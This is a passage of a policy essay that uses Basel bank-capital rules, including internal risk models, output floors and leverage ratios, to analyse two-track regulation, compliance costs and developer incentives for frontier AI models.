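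Balance-sheet totals could differ because the banks had different borrowers. Plosser and Santos avoided this problem in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) by studying American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under a single contract. Each bank separately estimated the same borrower's default probability. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the gap between banks reached 1 percentage point across a portfolio. If one bank in a syndicate puts the probability at 1% and another at 2%, the first needs 7.4 million in capital for a 100 million share of the loan and the second needs 9.2 million.

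This comparison shows that banks' estimates differ in a way that benefits banks with little capital, but it does not show which banks are right. Some evidence favors the banks with more capital, whose estimates better explained the interest rates on the loans. This suggests that the low estimates from the weaker banks contained less information about the borrower.

The fourth study, *Specialisation in Mortgage Risk under Basel II* (Benetton, Eckley and colleagues, 2017), examined 7 million British mortgages made between 2005 and 2015 and found a problem that arises even when every estimate is honest. Lenders using IRB had their largest capital advantage on the safest mortgages, those with big deposits, so they specialized in them. Lenders on the standard weights shifted toward riskier mortgages, where their disadvantage was smaller. The two-track system therefore concentrated the riskiest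 mortgages in the lenders with the least sophisticated risk management.

### Evidence in the models' favor

The case for the models is that they contain real information. For each type of loan, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their borrowers' average default rate over ten years. Estimated default probabilities generally rose with actual default rates and, on average, exceeded them for every type of loan. This is a better result than the German one, and it may well show that a decade of stricter supervision has worked.

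This is not a hard test, though. The ten years to 2024 included a pandemic, but governments kept many companies alive through it, so banks whose estimates only matched defaults in that period would be unprepared for a worse decade. The groups also overlapped heavily. For ordinary company loans, the two groups with the lowest default rates had nearly the same estimates, and differences in actual defaults left much of the variation between banks' estimates unexplained.

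Required capital depends on the size of a bank's default estimates as well as their order. A bank might estimate three borrowers' default probabilities at 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% when the true figures are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. It has ranked the borrowers correctly, but it holds about 23% too little capital for equal loans to the three. Good ranking may be enough for deciding whom to lend to, but setting capital also requires accurate probabilities.

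The EBA also asked supervisors to judge the estimates that differed from its benchmarks. They found almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios they judged 10% to 13% unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% unjustifiably high. Random errors would be about equally common in both directions, so these errors lean toward lower capital, though much less than the early studies might suggest.

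Large European banks also estimate default probabilities for their accounts, to decide how much to set aside for ordinary losses, and these estimates provide another check. If banks understated only the estimates that determine capital, their accounting estimates should be higher, but they are usually lower. At the median bank using advanced IRB, the accounting estimate was 81% of the capital estimate for ordinary companies and 63% for home loans. This is only weak evidence that banks estimate honestly, because capital estimates must include safety margins, accounting estimates follow current conditions more closely, and banks have their own reasons to keep those provisions low.

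The improvement has taken a lot of supervision. An earlier EBA analysis found that differences in balance sheets and regulation left half of the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets unexplained, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*. In 2016 EBA began a program to make the models more consistent. For company loans, the range of banks' average default estimates, excluding the most extreme banks, has since narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. Banks were meant to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but EBA expects some to take until 2026.

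The studies suggest that only part of the saving is earned, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The unearned part seems largest where a bank is short of capital and its supervisor is weak, which is also where a capital shortfall does the most damage.

### The output floor

Basel III's response, the output floor, lets models save a bank at most 27.5% of its standardized total.

Suppose one bank has made ten loans like the one in the example, totaling 1 billion, and a second bank has made the same ten loans plus ten more to companies with a default probability of 2%.

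| | Modelled risk-weighted assets | Standardized | Floor | Capital at 8% of the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe loans | 0.49 billion | 1 billion | 0.725 billion | 58 million |
| Ten safe and ten riskier loans | 1.64 billion | 2 billion | 1.45 billion | 131 million |

The first bank would need 40 million by its own model and 80 million under the standard weights. The floor sets its requirement at 58 million, so it keeps a little over half of the saving. The second bank's riskier loans have weights above 100%, which keeps it above the floor, so it keeps the whole saving on its safe loans. Because the floor applies to the total, it constrains banks whose loans all look safe but can miss an implausibly low estimate at a bank with a mixed portfolio.

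Most estimates of the floor's effect are modest. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates that the final reforms, applied in full, would raise core capital requirements for large international banks by 1.7%, mostly because of new rules for traded assets. For the smaller banks in the sample, the floor alone would add 3.6%, but lower leverage-ratio requirements would offset much of this, so the total would rise by 0.8%. These estimates assume that banks don't change their behavior.

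European banks could face a larger increase. Risk.net's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* calculates that a full floor would add €500.2 billion to their risk-weighted assets, or 8% on average. The Basel Committee puts the rise in core capital requirements for large European banks at 1.0%, but that figure combines all the final reforms and includes the leverage ratio, so the two are not directly comparable.

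The EU is phasing in the floor, which takes full effect only in 2033, and has relaxed it for loans like the one in the example. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. This lowers the floor for the example loan to about 47%, close to the modelled weight, so the bank keeps nearly all of the saving. The concession also makes the floor a weaker check on banks' estimates, because a bank qualifies for it by estimating a low default probability.

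### The retreat from models

Basel III also replaced banks' own estimates of loss rates on loans to large companies and other banks with fixed rates, but not every requirement rose. The Committee cut the fixed rate for ordinary unsecured company loans from 45% to 40% and dropped the 1.06 multiplier, so the modelled weight in the example falls to about 44%. It also set minimum values for the inputs that banks still estimate, such as 0.05% for a company's default probability.

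European banks already rely less on their own models than they did. By June 2025, IRB covered less than half of the lending and other exposures in EBA's data. The share was 57.6% at the largest banks and 13.3% at smaller ones. Exposures under the foundation version of IRB rose sharply that year as the new rules took effect. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reported that about 75% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had applied the Basel III reforms or were about to by March 2026.

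American regulators were wary of models from the start. After the 2004–05 impact study, they proposed extra safeguards, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Since 2014 the largest American banks have had to calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with standard weights and once with models, and meet the stricter requirement. This works like an output floor at 100%, because models can raise a bank's requirement above the standardized figure but cannot lower it. The banks therefore pay to maintain their models without getting any saving from them.

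In 2023 the three federal bank regulators proposed to end the use of internal models for lending, in a package that would have raised large banks' common equity requirements by about 16%. Banks fought the plan hard, and in March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026). The largest banks would replace their two calculations, or "stacks", with a single one that uses standard weights for lending. The new proposals would reduce the capital burden, according to *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders* (Koyluoglu, 2026). As of May they had no deadline for banks to comply, which makes it hard for risk teams to get money for the work, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

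The two American plans show that regulators can choose the method and the level of capital separately. A regulator can drop models and still reduce requirements by setting lower standard weights. Banks objected much more to the 2023 plan's higher total than to losing models that had not been saving them anything.

### The banks' objection

Banks that do save by using their own models argue that standard weights are too crude and that relying on them makes banks worse at managing risk. They are right that the weights are too crude, and the floor can even produce the problem it is meant to prevent. In the example, the bank with ten safe loans is bound by the floor. If it now lends 100 million to a company with a 2% default probability, its requirement rises by 72.5% of the standard amount, or 5.8 million, although the loan would need 9.2 million under the bank's own model. The same holds for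 about the first five such loans. Another safe loan would also add 5.8 million, although it would need only 4 million under the model. The bank therefore has the same reason to prefer weaker companies as it had under Basel I.

How often this happens depends on how many banks are at the floor, and a bank with a mixed portfolio may never reach it. The incentive weakens as the bank acts on it, because each risky loan brings the modelled total closer to the floor. But it is still a real drawback, and it most affects careful lenders to unrated companies, which are common in Europe.

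The claim about risk management is harder to judge. Large European banks would keep their models whatever the capital rules said, because they need default estimates for their financial statements and would lose money if they could not tell good borrowers from bad. But they might spend less on checking the models, and supervisors would have less reason to demand long default records and yearly comparisons of estimates with actual losses. On this point, the objection is stronger against abolishing IRB than against a floor, since a bank above the floor still gains from good estimates and a bank at the floor still has to produce them.

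## Incentives for AI developers under two tracks

A bank that gets permission to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach can lend more cheaply. A developer that left a standardized default would instead benefit from an earlier release, lighter safeguards and fewer outside audits. Whether it applied to leave the default would depend on whether these benefits outweighed the cost of an assessment that a regulator would accept.

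### What the duties cost

Most published estimates of compliance costs cover only testing and paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed figures for large models. It estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the EU's rules, which it considered the strictest version under negotiation, and assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months.

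| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost grows by about 70%. Compliance is therefore close to a fixed cost per model, and it is the largest share of investment for the smallest models. The shares look low partly because The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, counted the full price of chips that developers can reuse. 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.7 million at the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's final run, and compliance would add roughly 50% to that.

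American estimates are mostly in hours. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule for models above 10^26 operations would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would mean about 333 hours each for 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups called this far too low. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, but his company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, which gives him little obvious expertise in frontier models.

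In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $562,000. Asking language models is a weak way to estimate compliance time, and legislators later amended the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments left the core transparency duties largely intact.

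The larger percentages sometimes quoted for compliance costs don't fit frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. For a model that cost $300 million, 17% would be $51 million, more than a hundred times the €400,000 estimate, so the percentage must come from much smaller projects. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year, but that category covers uses such as hiring.

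These sums are small compared with the cost of building a leading model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

The estimates leave out safeguards and delay, which would probably be the most expensive parts of a strict default. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing, which would be $100 million on a computing budget of $500 million. The Future Society assumed that its evaluation team would need more than five months for a model at 10^26 FLOP, with salaries of about €120,000 a month. If the release had to wait for the team, a developer whose new model would add $1 billion a year in sales would lose about $83 million in sales each month. Such a developer would value a faster decision far more than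 an exemption from paperwork.

### When permission pays

Suppose a developer releases *n* models a year and the own-assessment track saves it *s* per model. The regulator approves its application with probability *p*, and the assessment programme costs *F* a year whatever the number of models. Applying pays if

$$n \times s \times p > F.$$

The following figures are invented. The default track costs $20 million per model, including safeguards, and the own-assessment track costs $8 million. The programme costs $30 million a year, and approval is certain.

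| Millions of dollars a year | One model | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the own-assessment track | 12 | 72 |
| Saving minus the programme's cost | –18 | 42 |
| Saving with a floor at 72.5% of the default | 5.5 | 33 |
| That saving minus the programme's cost | –24.5 | 3 |

The developer with six models applies, and the developer with one stays on the default. Without a floor, the programme saves a developer money if it has at least three models a year. A floor like Basel's keeps the cost per model at $14.5 million or more, which raises that minimum to six. Uncertainty about approval also discourages applications. If the larger developer had only a 40% chance of approval, its expected saving without a floor would be $28.8 million, too little for it to apply.

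*F* should include only the extra cost of satisfying the regulator. The largest developers already test their models under their own policies and, in California, under SB 53. If one of them could bring its existing programme up to the regulator's standard for $10 million, getting permission would be worth the cost even for a single model. A newcomer would have to spend the full $30 million.

### Harsh defaults and mild ones

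If the default cost $40 million per model instead of $20 million, the saving would rise from $12 million to $32 million, and even the developer with one model would apply. Companies would put more money into assessment, which is what the regulator wants, but a wrongly favorable finding would also be worth $32 million. A developer could get one without lying, by choosing easier tests or stopping testing early. German banks responded to a similar incentive, underestimating loan defaults only where the estimates affected their capital requirements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts similar behavior under the AI Act, where high costs encourage companies to get around as many requirements as they can, while heavy penalties keep them technically compliant.

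Expected fines would need to be at least as large as the saving from breaking the rules. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not offset a saving of $12 million, even if the state caught every offender, unless it counted many violations. In the EU, the maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, which is enough if the chance of being caught and fined that much exceeds 4%, or about 11% with the harsher default. Losing permission may be a better deterrent than a fine, because the developer with six models would lose $72 million a year in savings for as long as it stayed on the default.

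A mild default, by contrast, gives developers little reason to apply for permission. If the default cost $10 million per model, permission would save $2 million, and a developer would need more than 15 models a year to justify the $30 million programme. Current American laws are milder still. Even if permission saved the whole €1.4 million or so that The Future Society estimated for a model at 10^26 FLOP, the programme would be worthwhile only for a developer with about 20 models a year. If California and New York added a second track to their current laws, they might get no applications.

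### Small developers and small banks

Companies that can spread a fixed cost over many models have an advantage. *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) shows how this could make an industry riskier. In its model, one large bank competes for deposits with many small banks, each in its own town. Every bank chooses between a safe project and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but is worth less on average. Paying depositors more reduces the profit from the safe project, and above a critical interest rate the bank's owners prefer the risky one.

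If every bank must use IRB, fewer gamble than under a flat requirement, because the risky project needs more capital and the safe one less. But if IRB is optional and only the large bank can afford the fixed cost, that bank's capital costs fall and it offers depositors a higher rate. The small banks have to compete with that rate, and some switch to the risky project. Total risk can end up higher than without IRB. The large bank also has a reason to lobby for a complicated version of IRB, since it usually gains most when few others qualify.

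Banks in the model choose between only two projects. Hakenes and Schnabel concede that with a continuous range of choices, the large bank might become safer while the small ones became riskier, and total risk could rise or fall.

British mortgage lenders fit part of this account. Benetton and colleagues report that it was mainly the biggest lenders that adopted IRB, rather than those with the safest loans. All six of the largest lenders in the sample adopted it, as did four of their largest challengers.

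The effect on AI developers would probably be weaker. A saving of $12 million per model is 4% of a $300 million training programme, and rivals' access to chips and staff already differs by more than that. These laws mostly exclude very small companies, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* counts about five to eight companies subject to California's heavier duties.

The disadvantage would fall mainly on a company just above the threshold that trains one large model a year. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a 10^26-operation training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, and $12 million would be 15% of the cost of an $80 million run. David Sacks's complaint about the burden on smaller firms is a better argument against an expensive assessment programme than against the default itself.

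### Which models end up on each track

Repullo and Suarez, in *Loan Pricing Under Basel Capital Requirements*, predicted that safe companies would get cheaper loans from banks that use IRB, while risky companies would avoid higher rates by borrowing from banks on the standard weights. Benetton and colleagues found that lenders with IRB in Britain widened their discount for borrowers with large deposits by 0.31 percentage points more than other lenders did, and raised the share of these loans in their lending by 11 percentage points more.

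A similar sorting of AI models would affect how strict the default needs to be. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 are dangerous and that 60 of the harmless ones leave for the own-assessment track. The dangerous share of the remaining models rises from 10% to 25%, so a default set for the average model would then be too lenient. Under a strict default, the sorting is harmless and even useful, because the riskiest models stay under the heaviest safeguards.

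This assumes that the models that leave the default are the safer ones. In the example with six models, applying pays only if the chance of approval is above 42%, which is $30 million divided by $72 million. If the assessment approves 10% of dangerous models, a developer that knows its models are dangerous will not apply. If it approves 60% of them, that developer will. The cost of the programme can therefore screen out some dangerous models before the regulator assesses them. But with the default at $40 million per model, applying pays above a 16% chance, so the harsher the default, the more accurate the assessment must be to keep dangerous models out.

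Developers often don't know how dangerous their models are. When they don't, they all apply, and this screening fails. Suppose 90 harmless and 10 dangerous models are assessed. An assessment that approves 90% of the harmless models and 10% of the dangerous ones lets through 81 harmless models and one dangerous one. If it approves 60% of the dangerous ones, six get through. An assessment that can't distinguish the two groups approves the same share of each, so the regulator waives safeguards without learning anything about which models are dangerous.

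### Rules that change the incentive

A regulator can set a floor of minimum safeguards that apply whatever a developer's assessment finds. The floor should be a list of safeguards. Basel sets its floor as a percentage of a sum of money, but a floor on spending would be a mistake here, because a company that found a cheaper way to protect its weights would still have to spend the difference. The best candidates for the list are safeguards whose removal can have irreversible effects. A developer can switch a filter back on if its assessment turns out to be wrong, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. For any model that starts in a high tier, the floor should therefore include security for the weights and a ban on publishing them, while filters and monitoring could depend on the assessment.

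In the example, the floor more than halves the reward for an overly favorable finding, but only the largest developers would still apply. A floor therefore puts smaller developers at a greater disadvantage unless the regulator also lowers the fixed cost.

A different rule would let a developer's own assessment add duties to the default but never remove them. Developers would then gain nothing by applying with an optimistic assessment, but they would also have no reason to apply at all, so the law would have to make the assessment compulsory. American regulators did this when they required the largest banks to maintain models that could not lower their capital requirements. Developers would still prefer to find no dangers, because each one they found would bring new duties. The rule suits dangers that nobody can test well, since a favorable result should carry little weight in those cases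 anyway.

Regulators could also limit the size of the second track. Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, conclude that banks using IRB should be free to grow if they have plenty of capital or little to gain from risk, but that the best rule restricts their lending more as the temptation to take risks grows. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a new permission to one model, or to a limited number of users, until the developer had built up a record.

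Sharing the cost would help smaller developers most. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that small banks set up joint rating systems and pool their data. Three developers with one model each could split the $30 million programme and pay $10 million apiece, less than the $12 million each would save. Two developers would each pay $15 million, which is more than they would save. Models differ more than mortgages do, so developers couldn't share results, but they could share simulated networks, trial designs and the specialists who run the trials. However, rivals may not want the same people to see their unreleased models, and a testing service funded by its clients' fees would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. A public testing institute would avoid that conflict of interest.

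Regulators could also accept each other's decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls harmonization between jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. If three jurisdictions each required a separate $30 million programme before a developer could drop the same safeguards, the developer would pay $90 million to save $72 million.

### The case for a single track

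Letting developers choose between the default and their own assessment weakens the rules even when everyone is honest. Suppose that the right safeguards cost $20 million for each of a group of similar models, and that the default requires this amount. Each developer's own assessment is right on average but imprecise, and is equally likely to give $15 million or $25 million. Developers that get the higher figure stay on the default, and those that get the lower one apply to use their own assessment. Average spending falls to $17.5 million. Basel makes it hard for a bank to return to the standard weights, but a similar restriction wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer can run its assessment privately and apply only if the figure is below the default.

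A second track also takes up the regulator's staff time. Applications will come mostly from large developers that believe they can prove their models safe. Officials who spend months on those applications have less time to test models whose developers have no reason to apply.

But a single track must be either the default or self-assessment. Under the default, developers of harmless models bear the full regulatory burden, and no developer gains a legal benefit from making a model safer. Self-assessment produces a system much like California's today. Hakenes and Schnabel's best outcome, in which every bank uses IRB, does not support using only self-assessment for AI, because they assume that the risk weights are correct.

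Whether to add a second track should depend on how much the default duties cost developers. A single track is better while those duties are mainly reports and published frameworks, because a second would save developers very little and take up the regulator's time. If the default requires isolated networks, constant monitoring or months of waiting, compliance could cost tens of millions of dollars for each harmless model. That would be enough to justify a second track, with firm minimum requirements for the dangers that developers can test for.

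## Simple rules against risk-sensitive models under deep uncertainty

A developer's assessment uses far more information than a count of training compute, but it is not necessarily a better guide to danger, because extra information can make predictions worse when there are few past cases to learn from. Researchers have found this repeatedly in investment and, less consistently, in bank regulation.

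### Risk, uncertainty and sparse data

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they know the probabilities, as with dice, or can estimate them from many similar cases, as a champagne maker can by counting how many bottles burst. They face uncertainty when they can do neither. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, argue that financial crises involve uncertainty because they are rare, a small shock can spread unpredictably from bank to bank, and the outcome depends on beliefs that change as people learn. Credit card defaults are closer to risk, because a large bank sees thousands of them every year.

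Someone who knows the probabilities can only lose by ignoring information. Someone who has to estimate them from a sample faces a trade-off, because the expected error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the truth. Variance is how much its answer would change if it learned from a different sample, and noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A crude rule has high bias because it ignores real differences. A model with many parameters has low bias but high variance, because it also fits chance patterns in its sample.

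Suppose a bank sorts its borrowers into ten grades, whose true default rates average 1% and typically differ from that average by half a percentage point. The bank could estimate a separate rate for each grade or use a single rate for everyone. If each grade has *n* borrowers who default independently, the squared errors are roughly

$$\text{separate rates: } \frac{0.0099}{n}, \qquad \text{single rate: } 0.005^2 + \frac{0.0099}{10n}.$$

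With 50 borrowers in each grade, the separate estimates are typically off by 1.4 percentage points and the single rate by 0.7. With 5,000, the separate estimates are off by 0.14 points and the single rate by 0.5. The separate estimates become more accurate than the single rate at about 350 borrowers per grade. In practice they would need more, because defaults cluster in recessions, so each default carries less information.

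### Equal division against optimized portfolios

Investors face the same trade-off when dividing money among assets. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the mix with the best balance of return and risk, given each asset's expected return and how the assets' prices move together. The crude alternative is to put an equal share into each of the *N* assets, which requires no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models. They used seven sets of monthly returns and judged performance on data the models had not seen. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on either return relative to risk or the amount of trading required.

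They explain the result with two assets that each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The best mix is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the optimizer recommends putting 635% of the portfolio into it and betting 535% against the other. Even in less extreme cases, the error from dividing equally is often smaller than the optimizer's.

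A portfolio of 25 assets requires 350 such estimates, and one of 50 requires 1,325. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimizer would need more than 250 years of data to beat equal division with 25 assets and more than 500 years with 50, while investors typically use five or ten years.

DeMiguel and colleagues offer equal division as a benchmark rather than as advice. They expect optimizers to outperform it when the data cover a long period, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal division on some datasets than in the earlier study, but none beat it on all of them. The basic optimizer earned more than twice as much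 return per unit of risk as equal division on one set of 24 assets, but less than a third as much on a set of 11 industry portfolios.

Most of the assets in these tests were broad portfolios of shares, which differ less in risk than individual companies do, so treating them alike introduced little bias. Equal treatment would introduce more bias where differences in risk are large, as they are between a chatbot that can break into company networks and one that cannot.

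### The leverage ratio and the failures of 2007–09

A leverage ratio gives every bank asset the same weight, much as equal division does for an investor. Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that regulators should rely on it more. Haldane gave the speech at a Federal Reserve conference while he was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by keeping its angle of gaze roughly constant as it runs, without solving equations of motion. The Basel rules for banks, by contrast, had grown from 30 pages to 616, and a large bank might estimate several million parameters from a few decades of data or less.

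Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed a government rescue. The leverage ratios of those banks had been clearly lower than the survivors', by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

They also tested how much data a more detailed model needs. Using about 8,500 mostly small American banks, they predicted failures from five indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted this model to random samples of 100 banks, it predicted worse than any one of the indicators alone, and even worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than giving every bank the same chance, but still worse than liquidity alone. About 5% of these banks failed,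 so a sample of 100 contained only about five failures from which to estimate the importance of five indicators.

Aikman and colleagues later published a fuller version of the large-bank test, with 116 banks from 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each of 11 measures, they found the cutoff that best separated the failures from the survivors, and scored it by

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{false-alarm rate} - \text{hit rate}).$$

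The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the cutoff flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. A perfect measure scores –0.5, and a useless one scores 0.

| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | –0.20 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | –0.17 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | –0.11 |
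| Growth in total assets | 11.4% | 8.8% | –0.10 |
| Liquid assets as a share of all assets | 0.04 | 0.06 | –0.07 |

The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. It flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived. It caught UBS, which had a ratio of 1.7%, but missed Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6% and large holdings of subprime mortgages.

This is good evidence that the risk weights of the time added little for large banks. However, Aikman and colleagues chose the cutoffs knowing which banks had failed. The test also does not compare standard weights with banks' own models, because the risk-weighted ratios came from Basel I, which used a handful of fixed weights.

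For that comparison, they simulated long histories by joining ten-year blocks drawn at random from corporate default records for 1920 to 2011. They then calculated how often losses would exceed the required capital under Basel I, the Basel II standard weights, and a simplified internal ratings-based (IRB) method that estimated default rates from the previous five years.

| Share of years in which losses exceed capital | Basel I | Basel II standard weights | IRB with five years of data |
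|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large British bank's company loans | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Loans rated B | 1.2% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Loans rated CCC or lower | 30% | 19% | 6.4% |

The IRB formula aims for a failure rate of 0.1%, so the model failed ten times as often as intended on the typical portfolio. After a few calm years, the last bad year dropped out of the data and the required capital fell. The standard weights required 50% more capital on average, which explains part of their success, but they still did better when Aikman and colleagues scaled them down to the same average. The simulation also assumed that banks estimate risk honestly.

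The model did much better than the standard weights on the worst loans, because frequent defaults provided plenty of data and the fixed weights were far too low. Its results on other loans improved with more data, and it reached the 0.1% target with about 20 years of data. Adding a simple floor, which kept the estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, helped even more. With the floor, the model had no failures on loans rated from AA to B and generally required less capital than the standard weights.

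### The case for risk-sensitive rules

A regulator that used only a leverage ratio would encourage banks to take more risk, because the ratio requires the same capital for every asset, however risky. Basel I had this flaw for company loans, which all got the same weight. Under a 3% ratio, a bank needs 3 million of capital to hold 100 million of either safe government bonds or risky company loans. If the bonds earn 0.2 million a year and the loans earn 1.6 million, the return on capital is about 7% for the bonds and 53% for the loans.

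Banks that respond to this incentive also make the ratio less informative. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. Before the crisis, most countries regulated the risk-weighted ratio but not the leverage ratio, so the comparison between them was unfair to the risk-weighted ratio.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Haldane and Madouros found that among the 8,500 American banks, which already had to meet a leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They suggested that the American rule may have pushed banks toward riskier assets, or that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work well. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) make it possible to separate these explanations, because all 76 banks in their sample had more than $100 billion in assets.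 The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America and the leverage ratio was better elsewhere, which suggests that regulation mattered rather than size. But Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that size did matter. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped for smaller ones. More studies of the same crisis are unlikely to settle the question.

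In the speech *Simplicity, risk sensitivity and comparability*, Byres (2013), the Basel Committee's secretary general, said that an oversimplified risk model does not reflect reality, while hardly anyone can tell whether a very complex one does. That July the Committee published a discussion paper, *The regulatory framework* (2013), on how to balance simplicity, risk sensitivity and comparability. Any two of these are easier to achieve than all three. A leverage ratio is simple and makes banks easy to compare, but it does not reflect risk. Capital ratios based on internal models reflect risk, but they can differ between two banks with the same loans.

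### Why regulators kept both kinds of rule

Buckmann and colleagues also tested combinations, including a rule that flagged a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted ratio or stable funding fell below its respective minimum. If the regulator wanted to catch less than 80% of the failures, the leverage ratio alone did just as well. Above that level, the combination produced fewer false alarms and allowed each minimum to be lower. To catch 85% of the failures, the minimum leverage ratio had to be 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination.

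Each of the two capital rules limits what a bank can gain by exploiting the other. A bank that buys assets whose risk weights are too low eventually runs into the leverage ratio, and one that buys risky assets to make the most of its leverage ratio needs more risk-weighted capital. With a risk-weighted minimum of 8% and a leverage minimum of 3%, the leverage ratio binds when a bank's average risk weight is below

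$$\frac{3\%}{8\%} = 37.5\%.$$

Suppose two banks each have 1 billion of assets, and both report half the average risk weight that they should.

| | Bank with safer assets | Bank with riskier assets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average risk weight | 40% | 90% |
| Reported average risk weight | 20% | 45% |
| Capital the bank should have | 32 million | 72 million |
| Capital required by the reported weight | 16 million | 36 million |
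| Capital required by the leverage ratio | 30 million | 30 million |
| Shortfall under both rules together | 2 million | 36 million |

The leverage ratio corrects nearly all of the first bank's error and none of the second's. It is a backstop, meaning it takes effect only when the main rule requires too little capital. The output floor is also a backstop, but it still depends on risk weights because it is a percentage of the standardized total.

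As the minimum leverage ratio rises, it becomes the main constraint on more banks. At 4%, it would bind every bank with an average risk weight below 50%, and at 5%, every bank below 62.5%. Haldane and Madouros thought the Basel minimum of 3% was too low. They estimated that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms in the crisis, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure. They wanted the leverage ratio to count at least as much as risk-weighted capital, and said the evidence favored putting it first for the largest and most complex banks.

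Lenders with safe assets naturally prefer the leverage ratio to be only a backstop. Britain's Building Societies Association, whose members mostly make home loans, supported the ratio as a cross-check but opposed it as a parallel set of requirements. Basel III made the ratio a backstop, and the final reforms then restricted banks' risk models directly. An analysis published by SUERF (2023), a European forum for research on money and finance, describes those reforms as a step back toward simplicity.

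### Applying the argument to frontier AI

The best argument for simple AI rules is that there are no data on AI catastrophes. The European Commission could combine the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk into a single danger score, but it would have no way to estimate how much weight each criterion should get. The five-indicator bank model did worse than a constant prediction when it was fitted to about five bank failures, and an AI regulator has no catastrophes to fit a model to. Mehta's formula, which multiplies compute by scores for autonomy and reach, has the same weakness. It treats doubling the autonomy score as exactly as serious as doubling compute, and no record of harm supports that.

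**Nobody has checked compute against failures**, however, which considerably weakens the analogy with the leverage ratio. A fixed compute threshold has no variance, since it doesn't depend on a sample, but its bias could be very large. Simplicity doesn't make a measure good, since asset growth is as simple as the leverage ratio but was about half as useful in the test of 116 banks. Regulators know this only because 42 of the banks failed. Compute could be as informative about catastrophe as leverage is about bank failure, or as weak a guide as asset growth, but there have been no catastrophes to test it against.

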